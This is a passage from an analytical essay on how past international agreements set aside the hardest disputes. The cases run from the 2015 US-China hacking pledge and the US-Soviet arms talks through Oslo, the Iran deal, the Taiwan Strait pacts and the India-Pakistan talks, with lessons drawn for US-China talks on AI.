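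The narrower subject suited both sides. Washington did not want to give up its own spying, and Beijing could promise to stop something it said it had never done. Neither had to admit anything, so the two sides could leave out the question that had stalled the working group. But the agreement included no way to verify compliance, and an offender had already shown that it would deny the facts.

### Did the hacking stop?

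FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) gives the best public count of break-ins from the time. The company tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or supported Chinese state interests, and identified 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them into networks of American organisations and 80 elsewhere. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported FireEye's finding that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90% in two years. American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that Beijing appeared to be keeping its promise.

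But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and around the time that China walked out of the working group. FireEye attributed the decline to several causes. Xi was centralising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes, researchers had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and the US government had brought charges and threatened sanctions. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one part of a longer change that was already under way.

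Hacking dropped further shortly before Xi's visit. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, a longer version of the Reuters story, calls this drop the steepest. FireEye thought somebody might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment during the summit. The negotiations may therefore have had some effect before the two countries reached an agreement, though a temporary pause would look the same in the data.

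FireEye counted only the intrusions it could see through its own investigations and products, so its count depended partly on who its customers were. Its monthly chart shows active intrusions, so a fall could reflect shorter intrusions as well as fewer new ones. The count would also fall if hackers got better at hiding.

Some groups clearly had not stopped. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or chemicals for producing them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group had collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently in preparation for stealing them. Navigation software can guide a missile or go into a commercial product. The pledge prohibits stealing it for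 commercial advantage but not for military use, and an investigator who sees only the theft cannot tell which use the thief intended.

The optimism had faded by November 2018, when Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the 2015 agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with stealing from technology companies and from firms that run other companies' networks. The prosecutors dated the thefts from the network firms from about 2014, so some took place while FireEye's numbers were falling. The Justice Department said the activity violated the agreement, and Beijing denied the accusation.

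By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and Washington was imposing tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports. A threat of sanctions restrains a government only if it expects to avoid them by behaving well, so the tariffs may have weakened China's reasons to keep its 2015 pledge on hacking. The hackers may also have moved from the army to the intelligence service without changing their purpose, in which case the earlier fall in hacking was partly the result of a reorganisation.

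### Recording a dispute and narrowing it

The Shanghai Communiqué gave each government a public statement to point to whenever Taiwan came up, and neither could breach it merely by disagreeing. The 2015 hacking pledge contained a rule, so one side could accuse the other of breaking it. A narrow agreement with a rule is therefore more useful if somebody can detect violations, but it becomes a new source of dispute if nobody can prove them.

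Narrowing an issue also requires a suitable place to divide it. Both governments spied and wanted to keep spying, so they could leave that part out without either giving up much. Their positions on Taiwan were not symmetrical in this way. China could not exempt half of its claim, and the most Kissinger could do was separate troops from recognition and address them at different speeds. Chip controls resemble Taiwan in this respect, because one government imposes them and the other wants them lifted. The two sides could still try to divide the controls by type of chip or use, but the line between civilian and military computing would be as unclear as it is for navigation software.

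In both cases, outside pressure made the agreement worth signing, and the agreement weakened as that pressure faded. The hacking pledge came under strain within about three years. The opening to China rested on a more lasting pressure, the Soviet threat, which continued for almost two decades after Nixon's visit. By the time that threat disappeared, the two countries had embassies and a large trade to lose. The AI talks rest on a shared fear of accidents and criminals, and it is not yet clear whether that fear will lead either government to give up much.

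### Do Chinese negotiators always want principles first?

Zhou's insistence on fundamental questions fits a well-known description of Chinese diplomacy by Richard Solomon, who had worked for Kissinger at the National Security Council. His classified 1985 study, released in declassified form as RAND's *Chinese political negotiating behavior, 1967-1984* (1995), was meant to prepare senior American officials for meetings with their Chinese counterparts. Solomon writes in *Pursuing Interests Through ‘Old Friends’* that Chinese officials press early for agreement on general principles and later use those principles to criticise the other side's position on details.

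*Negotiating with Chinese Companies*, a guide by the law firm Harris Sliwoski, attributes a similar view to the political scientist Lucian Pye, who studied business talks. Pye found Chinese negotiators tenacious about principles and surprisingly flexible about details. The talks of July 1971 partly fit this pattern. Zhou would not drop the claim to Taiwan, but he let recognition wait once the two sides had agreed on a direction.

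Solomon drew this pattern from American records of talks with one country, in a period dominated by one issue, and most of the Chinese officials in those talks answered to Mao or Deng. His study therefore cannot show that other governments behave differently. In the ambassadorial talks, Washington wanted a general renunciation of force, and the experiments with Israelis and Palestinians found that the weaker party preferred to start with the hardest issue. China was asking the United States to change the situation in Taiwan, and it may have put the principle first because of that position in the dispute, regardless of its negotiating culture.

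The practice has also changed. The US Institute of Peace's edition of Solomon's book includes an essay by the diplomat Chas Freeman on what has and hasn't changed since the original study. In 2015 China accepted a specific rule Washington had sought, although the two governments had never agreed on the principles behind it. In 2026 it accepted a channel for incidents before the two sides had defined an incident.

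## What happened when US-Soviet arms talks set the hardest weapons aside?

China's claim to Taiwan stayed much the same while diplomats put off discussing it. But if negotiators leave a weapon out of a treaty, either side can build more of it while they talk. This happened after the first US-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles in 1972. In 1963 and 1987, the two governments also left out the item that divided them most, but the results were much better.

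### A test ban without the underground tests

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested bombs in the open air, and the fallout drifted far beyond the test sites. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban. At first they hoped to prohibit every test, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on instruments that record tremors. Washington would not accept any plan without on-site inspection of suspicious tremors, according to a participant's oral history from ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. Moscow thought the inspectors would be spies.

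By 1962 the two sides were arguing about how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had often said that three were enough. That December he accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four, but the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, said he had mentioned eight to ten. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Dean made the supposed offer in two informal conversations without an interpreter.

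Negotiators broke the deadlock by dropping underground tests from the treaty. Governments can detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from a distance, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. In September 1961, President Kennedy and the British prime minister had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, but Moscow insisted on a complete ban. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes how Khrushchev suddenly changed his mind on 2 July 1963, saying a limited ban was feasible because it avoided the inspection issue. Two weeks later he told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would not allow even one inspection. The delegation had already guessed this because the Soviet geophysicists they knew were not answering their phones.

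The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days, working from an American and British draft of August 1962. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, also stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact, and Harriman set aside the issue of the spread of nuclear weapons when the Soviets showed no interest in it.

The nuclear powers had carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. Fallout dropped considerably after the treaty, which was the main aim of the ban's supporters, although France and China did not sign and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But the arms race continued, and EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that underground testing increased. Kennedy had won the support of American military leaders by promising them an aggressive underground programme, and officials began preparing tests with higher yields the same month the three governments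 signed.

The treaty may also have delayed a complete ban. Kimball and Boese point out that it removed the most visible part of the arms race and so eased public pressure for further agreements. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit the size of underground tests. Henry Kissinger recalled in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that in the follow-up talks the Soviets accepted on-site inspection for the first time. But American liberals opposed the deal because they wanted a complete ban, and conservatives saw no reason to rescue it. Negotiators did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, 33 years after the first treaty, and it has not entered into force.

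Leaving out underground tests was still a sensible choice in July 1963. Khrushchev had ruled out all inspections and Washington insisted on them, so the alternative was probably no treaty. The omission also gave neither side a special advantage, because both could keep testing underground.

### Which weapons come first?

The next dispute was over anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are designed to shoot down incoming missiles. The Soviet Union began building one around Moscow in the mid-1960s. American officials feared that each side would add missiles to overwhelm the other's defences, and President Johnson wanted talks before this race began.

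Johnson met the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* shows that Kosygin refused to discuss missile defences alone. He said that offensive weapons were a much greater cause of tension, and that he would agree to talks only if they covered both. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, replied that he was proposing exactly that. Kosygin then said the two governments should first discuss Vietnam and the Middle East.

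Kosygin's objection cannot have been the only obstacle. Kieninger (2016), *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, writes that the Soviet leadership had not authorised Kosygin to bargain and wanted to catch up with the United States before negotiating. A table in Potter (1977), *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, lists 570 Soviet intercontinental missiles and 1,054 American ones in 1967. By 1970 the Soviet total had risen to 1,299 and the American total had not changed.

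By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the two governments had more or less swapped positions. President Nixon had tried to make the talks depend on progress in political disputes such as Vietnam, but the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, objected that he saw no direct link. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) points out that in 1970 Moscow wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, which would have let its missile programme continue. Kissinger refused because he thought a separate ABM agreement would leave Washington with no way to persuade Moscow to slow that programme.

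In 1967 Moscow put off the talks while it was catching up in missiles, and in 1970 it proposed a first agreement that left those missiles out. Either approach would let it keep building them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) observes that states often use arms talks to seek an advantage, for instance by limiting the weapons that help their rival most.

On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise that Kissinger and Dobrynin had worked out in private. They would conclude a treaty on missile defences along with some limits on offensive weapons. A year later Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites, and a five-year Interim Agreement capped the number of missile launchers.

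### The warheads that SALT I left out

The Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. This mattered because a MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States first tested one in August 1968, partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences.

MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker would use up its whole force to destroy 500 of the other side's missiles. If each carries three, the attacker can hit every silo twice with 667 missiles and still have 333 left.

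In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. He warned that if negotiators left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon would not let him make the proposal to the Soviets. In March 1970 a State Department memo, *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), still concluded that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best.

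The governments had little time to agree on a ban on testing MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target, because a ban would be much easier to check if they agreed to it before either had finished testing. Satellites and radar can observe a flight test, but a missile in its silo looks the same whether it carries one warhead or several. Potter quotes a former CIA official who thought inspectors would have to look inside the missile's nose or X-ray it at close range to tell the difference. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVs on intercontinental missiles and planned 21 more within a year. Neither delegation raised the subject when talks opened that November, and Nixon had forbidden the US delegation to do so.

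In April 1970 each government finally made a proposal on MIRVs.

| Activity | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment on missiles | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each side's proposal allowed the activity that side most needed. The United States had almost finished testing, so its proposal would have let it keep stockpiling MIRVs while the Soviet Union could not even develop one. The Soviet proposal would have let Moscow catch up on tests, and without inspectors Washington could not have checked whether Soviet factories were producing MIRVs.

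The American delegation saw the problem and asked to add a production ban, but Washington refused, one of the delegates told the broadcaster WGBH. Kieninger argues that the White House, under pressure from Congress to offer a ban, wanted the Soviets to reject its proposal. American briefing notes from the time of the Moscow summit, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), blame the Soviet terms instead. But they also say that MIRV was the only offensive programme the United States had under way, which helps explain why the White House was reluctant to trade it.

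In June 1970, two months after making its proposal, the United States put its first ten MIRVed missiles into service. The same month, John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, warned Nixon that if MIRVs were separated from the rest of the package, the two sides might not be able to negotiate a ban later.

The launcher limits held while the number of warheads rose. *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016) includes an estimate by two Russian analysts, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, that the United States went from about 5,000 strategic warheads in 1970 to almost 10,000 in 1978. White House officials relied on the American lead in warheads to defend SALT I. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the missiles the agreement allowed would carry about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700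 Soviet ones. But the Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them in 1974, adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Soviet missiles were larger, so in time they could carry more warheads.

The ABM Treaty did not slow the deployment of MIRVs. Some American officials had expected strict limits on defences to remove the need for more offensive weapons, and MIRVs had seemed the clearest example. But the US military also wanted the extra warheads to aim at Soviet missiles and bases, and that reason remained after the treaty.

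By 1973 Kissinger was trying to limit MIRVs from a weaker position. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he told Nixon that a freeze would look one-sided and that Moscow might reply by asking the United States to dismantle its own MIRVs. He still proposed a similar measure to Brezhnev, a halt to Soviet tests of MIRVs on land-based missiles, and Brezhnev flatly rejected it.

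At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed that each side could have up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, more than the 1,046 the United States had been planning in its two existing programmes.

SALT I also left out American nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach the Soviet Union. Moscow wanted compensation for these "forward-based systems" until Brezhnev dropped the demand at Vladivostok. They remained a grievance, but leaving them out did much less damage than leaving out MIRVs, because the aircraft were familiar weapons and no new technology was about to double their striking power.

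### Could the two governments have banned MIRVs?

At a press briefing on 3 December 1974, soon after the Vladivostok summit, Kissinger said, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Michael Krepon doubts that Kissinger had failed to think them through. In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), he cites a July 1970 memo in which Kissinger explained to Nixon that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs too. Kissinger accepted the risk because the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year and the United States was relying on MIRVs to respond.

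Kissinger's defenders say a ban was never really available. American military leaders insisted that nobody could verify it without on-site inspection, but this argument is weak for 1969 because McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. The objection became stronger after the summer of 1970, when the United States finished its tests and a test ban could no longer reassure Moscow about American missiles.

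The political objection, that a MIRV ban may have been out of reach, is harder to answer. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and tight ABM limits and then persuaded the Soviets, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016).

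It is also unclear what Moscow would have accepted. In Time's 1983 *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger claimed that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. The delegation member interviewed by WGBH said senior Soviet officials later told him that their government would have agreed to stop testing, even though the Americans had already tested a MIRV and the Soviets had not. Both accounts are recollections, and the second reports what officials believed their superiors would have done. Brezhnev's reaction in 1973 suggests that Soviet leaders disliked any freeze that preserved an American lead.

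Potter also questions how much harm MIRVs did. By 1975, submarine-launched missiles made up 31% of each country's strategic missiles and bombers. These would survive a surprise attack, so neither country could have disarmed the other. He thought it was still possible to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles, the most dangerous kind.

The best chance to ban MIRVs was probably in 1969, before the United States had finished testing them. Washington never made a serious offer, so nobody can know whether Moscow would have accepted one. A test moratorium during the talks would have been a way to find out without giving up much. Without one, both countries spent the next decade building the warheads. Kissinger himself concluded in his 1983 essay that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach". Arbatov and Dvorkin date the first real reversal to a treaty signed in 1991.

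### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defending the United States against missiles, partly with weapons in space. Late that year the Soviets walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe because new American missiles were arriving there. When talks resumed in early 1985, the two governments agreed to treat strategic, intermediate-range and space weapons as interrelated. Moscow could then refuse to cut missiles unless Washington restrained SDI.

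At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing on very deep cuts, including the removal of all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. But Gorbachev would accept the cuts only as a package that confined SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan complained that the Soviets had tied every area of nuclear arms control to killing SDI.

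Soviet notes in the National Security Archive show that by 30 October Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for SDI research. But the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, soon weakened Reagan and removed some of the aides who had supported the Reykjavik ideas.

In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to separate intermediate-range missiles from the package and conclude an agreement on them without delay. Politburo notes, also in the National Security Archive, record his suspicion that Washington would pretend to want an agreement while it gained time to develop SDI. But he thought untying the package would make the biggest impression on world opinion.

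Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

### How much did the separation explain?

The timing suggests that separating the missile talks from SDI mattered a great deal. The two leaders had already mostly agreed at Reykjavik on what to do about intermediate-range missiles in Europe, but the link to SDI stopped them from signing. They had a treaty ten months after Gorbachev dropped that link.

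But the earlier talks on these missiles, from 1981 to 1983, had also been separate, and they failed. Reagan wanted both sides to give up the missiles completely. The Soviet leaders of the time refused because they had already deployed theirs and the Americans had not. Separating the issue again in 1987 would have achieved little if Moscow had kept its old position.

Gorbachev changed that position substantially. He agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to let American inspectors into Soviet bases, which Khrushchev had refused to do in 1963. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that he also gave up the new SS-23, a missile the Soviet army had only just deployed. He had reason to make these concessions because military spending was straining the Soviet economy, and by then the United States had missiles in Europe that it could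 remove in return. Reagan needed a success after Iran-Contra.

The separation therefore explains why the two sides could sign in 1987 without settling SDI, but the treaty's terms owe more to Gorbachev's new approach. In contrast, Moscow kept the talks on strategic weapons tied to space defences until September 1989, and the two governments signed a strategic arms treaty only in July 1991. That link was probably not the only cause of the delay, because strategic weapons were also more complicated.

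Leaving SDI out of the INF Treaty did Moscow very little harm, because the programme remained in research and the United States never deployed the space weapons Gorbachev had feared. The treaty also left out missiles on ships and aircraft, and those of any third country. It ended in August 2019, after the United States withdrew.

### When is an omission costly?

Omitting MIRVs did the most damage because they were ready to deploy just as the talks began. SDI was still many years from producing a weapon in 1987, so Gorbachev could wait to see whether it would work. The damage from omitting underground testing fell between the two. Testing continued without a pause and helped both countries design new warheads, but it did not suddenly change the balance between them.

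Delay also affected how easily each side could verify a later agreement. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground no matter how many tests came before it, so governments could put off limiting these tests until they had better instruments. But once a country had tested its MIRVs, satellites could not show which of its missiles carried them. Negotiators can put off an issue more safely if a later agreement will be at least as easy to verify.

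The side that is ahead will often misjudge the risks of leaving a weapon out of the talks, because it benefits at first. Kissinger wrote in 1983 that the Nixon administration had doubted Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. Yet in 1969 Smith's agency had predicted that the largest Soviet missiles could carry up to eight MIRVs each by 1978. With eight on each missile, 400 missiles could deliver 3,200 warheads against about 1,000 American silos.

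A temporary freeze can limit the harm from leaving a weapon until later. The nuclear powers stopped testing for nearly three years while they negotiated over the test ban, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. During SALT I, the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons, but Nixon went ahead with MIRVs.

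AI computing power resembles MIRVs more than SDI in that it is growing quickly. If the US-China talks leave it out, both countries will keep adding chips and data centres while officials discuss incidents. Washington may be comfortable with that as long as it expects to stay ahead, as Nixon was with MIRVs. If the two governments wanted to check a limit on computing power several years from now, they would have much more hardware to count, though whether they could still do it is a separate technical question.

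## When has postponing the central dispute undone an agreement?

Leaving MIRVs out of SALT I made the agreement much less useful, but neither government abandoned it. Other agreements that postponed the main dispute have collapsed, most clearly the Oslo accord between Israel and the Palestinians. The Iran nuclear agreement and the trade pacts between China and Taiwan also ran into trouble over issues the negotiators had set aside, though other causes contributed in both cases. Putting the main dispute on the agenda doesn't guarantee success either, as India and Pakistan found with Kashmir.

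### Oslo and the five-year wait

In September 1993, after secret talks in Norway, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed a Declaration of Principles. The United Nations' *Letter dated 8 October 1993 from the Permanent Representatives* (1993) contains the text. The declaration gave the Palestinians limited self-government for up to five years in the West Bank and the Gaza Strip, which Israel had occupied since 1967. In Article V, the two sides postponed Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, security arrangements and borders to talks on a permanent settlement, which had to start by the beginning of the third year of self-government.

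A second agreement, signed in September 1995, set 4 May 1996 as the start date for the permanent talks. Its closing articles, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 December 1995 from the Permanent Representatives* (1995), barred both sides from taking any step that would change the "status" of the West Bank and Gaza in the meantime. The talks opened on time, but Israel elected a new government later that month, and the leaders did not bargain seriously over Jerusalem and borders until 2000. By then they had missed the deadline for finishing, which the Center for Israel Education gives as 4 May 1999.

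People disagreed about what "status" meant. Joel Singer, the Israeli delegation's legal adviser, argued that the clause stopped Israel from annexing the territories but did not apply to settlements. MERIP's *Settlement Expansion Update* (1996) reports that Benjamin Netanyahu, the new prime minister, also thought the wording was loose enough to allow building. But a news report from 2000, Al Bawaba's *Peace Now*, assumed that Israel had implicitly agreed to a freeze.

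The negotiators deliberately left a settlement freeze out of the 1993 declaration. Singer (2018), in *Twenty Five Years Since Oslo*, recalls that Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin told him to refuse any limits on settlements, and that the PLO accepted this. Singer assumes that Rabin wanted to fight the settlers only once, when he had a permanent agreement to offer the public.

So Israel kept building settlements. The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics' *Number of Settlers in the Settlements in the West Bank* gives 122,320 settlers in 1993 and 205,113 in 2000, a rise of 68%, excluding the part of Jerusalem that Israel had annexed. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem puts the rise at almost 100%. The settler population was already growing before Oslo, and by the Palestinian figures it had doubled in the seven years before 1993. But each year of delay added to the number of people Israel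 might have to move under a permanent agreement.

In a late-1990s lecture summarised in Middle East Forum's *A Very Bad Agreement, but the Only Agreement Possible*, Singer compared Oslo's five-year interim period to the last two days before a ceasefire, when each army tries to improve its position. He said that Netanyahu was building at Har Homa, on the edge of Jerusalem, to avoid having to make concessions there later.

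Opponents of the agreement also had five years to wreck it. An Israeli settler killed 29 Palestinians at prayer in Hebron in 1994, Hamas and other Palestinian groups attacked Israelis, and an Israeli extremist assassinated Rabin in November 1995. Singer blames Yasser Arafat, the PLO leader, for doing almost nothing to stop the Palestinian attacks, and Rabin for making the PLO responsible for internal security among Palestinians. Singer writes from the Israeli side and helped negotiate the agreement, so he isn't neutral, but he is quite hard on his own government.

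Singer still defends Oslo as the only agreement possible at the time. The PLO was losing money and influence because it had sided with Iraq in the war over Kuwait, and new leaders were gaining support in the territories. Many Israelis were worn down by the Palestinian uprising. Both sides therefore wanted an agreement, but probably not enough to give way on Jerusalem or refugees. Singer found that Arafat, who had made hard concessions until then, became entirely rigid when the talks reached those subjects.

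This defence is stronger for postponing Jerusalem and refugees than for omitting a settlement freeze. Israel could have paused construction without deciding the future of any existing settlement, and Singer now counts the failure to do so among the government's three main errors. Omitting the freeze made the agreement harder to complete, but it also made it easier to pass. The Israeli parliament approved the 1995 agreement by only 61 votes to 59, according to ECF's *Israeli-Palestinian Interim Agreement (Oslo II, 1995)*, and a freeze might have cost Rabin his majority.

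### What the Iran agreement left out

The two sides at Oslo at least set a date for the issues they postponed. The negotiators of the July 2015 Iran nuclear agreement left out two major issues, Iran's ballistic missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, many of them for 10 to 15 years, and the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. A separate UN resolution called on Iran not to develop missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, but Iran said its missiles were not designed for that.

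President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the agreement. Trump (2018), in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, complained about both omissions, but he also attacked the terms the agreement did include, under which Iran could go on enriching uranium, the limits would expire, and inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He argued that Iran could soon be on the verge of a bomb "even if Iran fully complies".

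Trump did not name any limit that Iran had broken. Since early 2016, international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, except that it slightly exceeded its heavy water limit twice that year. Trump's own administration had certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017. The documents he cited as proof of a lie, which Israel had just published, mostly concerned work done before the agreement.

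The omissions explain only part of the withdrawal. If the agreement had covered missiles, Trump could still have objected to the expiry dates. Iran also refused to bargain over missiles, so requiring their inclusion might have prevented any agreement. During his election campaign, Trump had promised to leave the deal (Sherman, Greenberg and Kruzel 2018, *Trump withdraws U.S. from the Iran nuclear deal*). The agreement never had broad support in Washington. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution against it, two fewer than they needed.

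One of Trump's arguments applies to other partial agreements. He said that Iran had used the money from lifted sanctions to build missiles and support terrorism, and that its military budget had grown by almost 40%. Money is easy to move between purposes, so paying a country for restraint on one issue can worsen another that the agreement leaves out. The same would happen if Washington sold China more chips in return for a testing rule and the chips went to the army.

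Leaving the Iran nuclear deal did not bring the United States closer to settling the issues the deal had left out. The White House listed eight conditions for a new agreement, including an end to nuclear-capable missiles and to support for armed groups, according to the Center for Israel Education. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, responded by demanding that European governments promise not to seek talks on missiles or Iran's regional activities, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Trump Withdraws from the Iran Nuclear Deal*. In 2019 Iran also began to exceed the deal's nuclear limits.

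### Economics first across the Taiwan Strait

Ma Ying-jeou, Taiwan's president from 2008 to 2016, put off the dispute over sovereignty without setting a date to return to it. His government and Beijing would take easy matters before hard ones, and economics before politics. Beijing wanted this order too. In 2008 two of its senior officials on Taiwan policy, Jia Qinglin and Dai Bingguo, stressed that economics had to come first, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

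For several years the rule worked well. *President Ma Ying-jeou's Strategies to Promote ECFA in Taiwan* (Sun, 2012) records that two semi-official bodies had negotiated 16 agreements by August 2012. The most important was the Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement (ECFA), which they signed in June 2010 to lower tariffs and other barriers to trade. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Chiang Ping-kun, called even this agreement "the tougher element of the easier part", as quoted by the Hoover Institution.

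But the two governments disagreed about how long they could postpone political talks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Copes with a Weakened Ma Administration* describes how Xi Jinping pressed Ma for political talks leading to a peace agreement, while much of the Taiwanese public opposed such talks. Each economic agreement brought Beijing closer to expecting something in return.

Many people in Taiwan also doubted that economics and politics were separate. Ma's government insisted that ECFA did not touch on sovereignty, and gave this as its reason for not holding a referendum. The government rejected four referendum proposals, according to the Taipei Times (2011). The next major agreement, signed in June 2013, would have opened service industries such as banking and publishing-related trades to firms from across the strait. In March 2014, after a lawmaker from Ma's party cut short the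 committee review, students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks. The legislature never approved the agreement.

The political scientist Dafydd Fell thinks the services agreement became central to the protests because Taiwanese society was deeply divided over economic integration with China. People who feared that trade would make Taiwan dependent on Beijing saw each agreement as a step towards settling the postponed question in Beijing's favour. Palestinians objected to new settlements on similar grounds, but in this case Taiwan's own government had accepted the agreements.

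The protests stopped the next agreement but did not undo the earlier ones. ECFA remained in force when Ma left office, and China began to withdraw some of its tariff cuts only in 2024. Postponing the dispute over sovereignty brought Taiwan several years of useful agreements and then stopped working. Soon after the protests, a Taipei Times (2014) editorial concluded that the policy had lost momentum. It proposed a legally recognised committee in which the government and opposition could agree on an approach to China. Ma might have kept more support if he had tried this in 2008.

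### Kashmir among eight subjects

India and Pakistan agreed on an agenda by each accepting the subject the other most wanted to discuss. Both claim Kashmir, and Pakistan had long refused to deal with much else until they settled it. Padder explains in *The Composite Dialogue between India and Pakistan* (2012) that in 1997 India agreed to include Kashmir and Pakistan agreed to include terrorism. The two governments then added six subjects, including trade, a river project, the disputed coastal inlet of Sir Creek, and the Siachen Glacier, where their armies had faced each other since 1984.

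India and Pakistan discussed all eight issues in parallel. India's defence secretary, for example, handled Siachen, and its home secretary handled terrorism, according to Business Standard's *Timeline of dialogue process between India, Pakistan*. A war in 1999 ended the first attempt, but the governments revived the dialogue in 2004 and completed four rounds.

India and Pakistan got their best results on practical matters. They started a bus service across the line that divides Kashmir, agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, and released hundreds of prisoners. They resolved none of the major disputes. They could not even settle the dispute over the Siachen glacier, although altitude, weather and terrain cause 97% of the Indian casualties there and both countries would save money by leaving. Unofficial envoys made more progress on Kashmir, but political trouble in Pakistan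 prevented the leaders from acting on it.

Padder also writes that Pakistan wanted quick results in return for giving up its demand to settle Kashmir first, while India preferred to go slowly and build up economic links. Because the talks on the eight subjects did not have to produce a common text, neither government could easily tie progress on its favourite subject to progress on the other's.

On 25 and 26 November 2008, senior Indian and Pakistani officials met in Islamabad to discuss terrorism. On the second day, gunmen attacked Mumbai. They killed 166 people, and investigators later found that they had planned the attack from Pakistan, according to DW. India suspended the whole dialogue. Business Recorder (2008) lists Sir Creek, water, Siachen, Kashmir and trade among the talks that stopped, though most of them had nothing to do with the attack.

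Kashmir was on the agenda, so leaving it out cannot explain the breakdown. Faster progress on Kashmir might have weakened support for the militants, but people who want to stop talks can attack under any agenda. Discussing the issues in parallel gave the talks little protection because a single political decision could still stop them all. Pakistan later proposed resuming the dialogue and called Kashmir the "core issue", while India replied that trust had to be rebuilt first, The Hindu reported.

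Some of the agreements outlasted the talks. Trade across the line in Kashmir had begun only a month before the attacks, and Padder reports that it grew from two trucks a week to 250, even though traders had to barter and had no direct telephone link. An AI incident channel might similarly survive a suspension of the US-China trade talks, but only if the two governments have already staffed and started using it.

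### One final text at Helsinki

At the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (1973 to 1975), 35 governments also divided a long agenda among separate committees, but these committees had to finish together.

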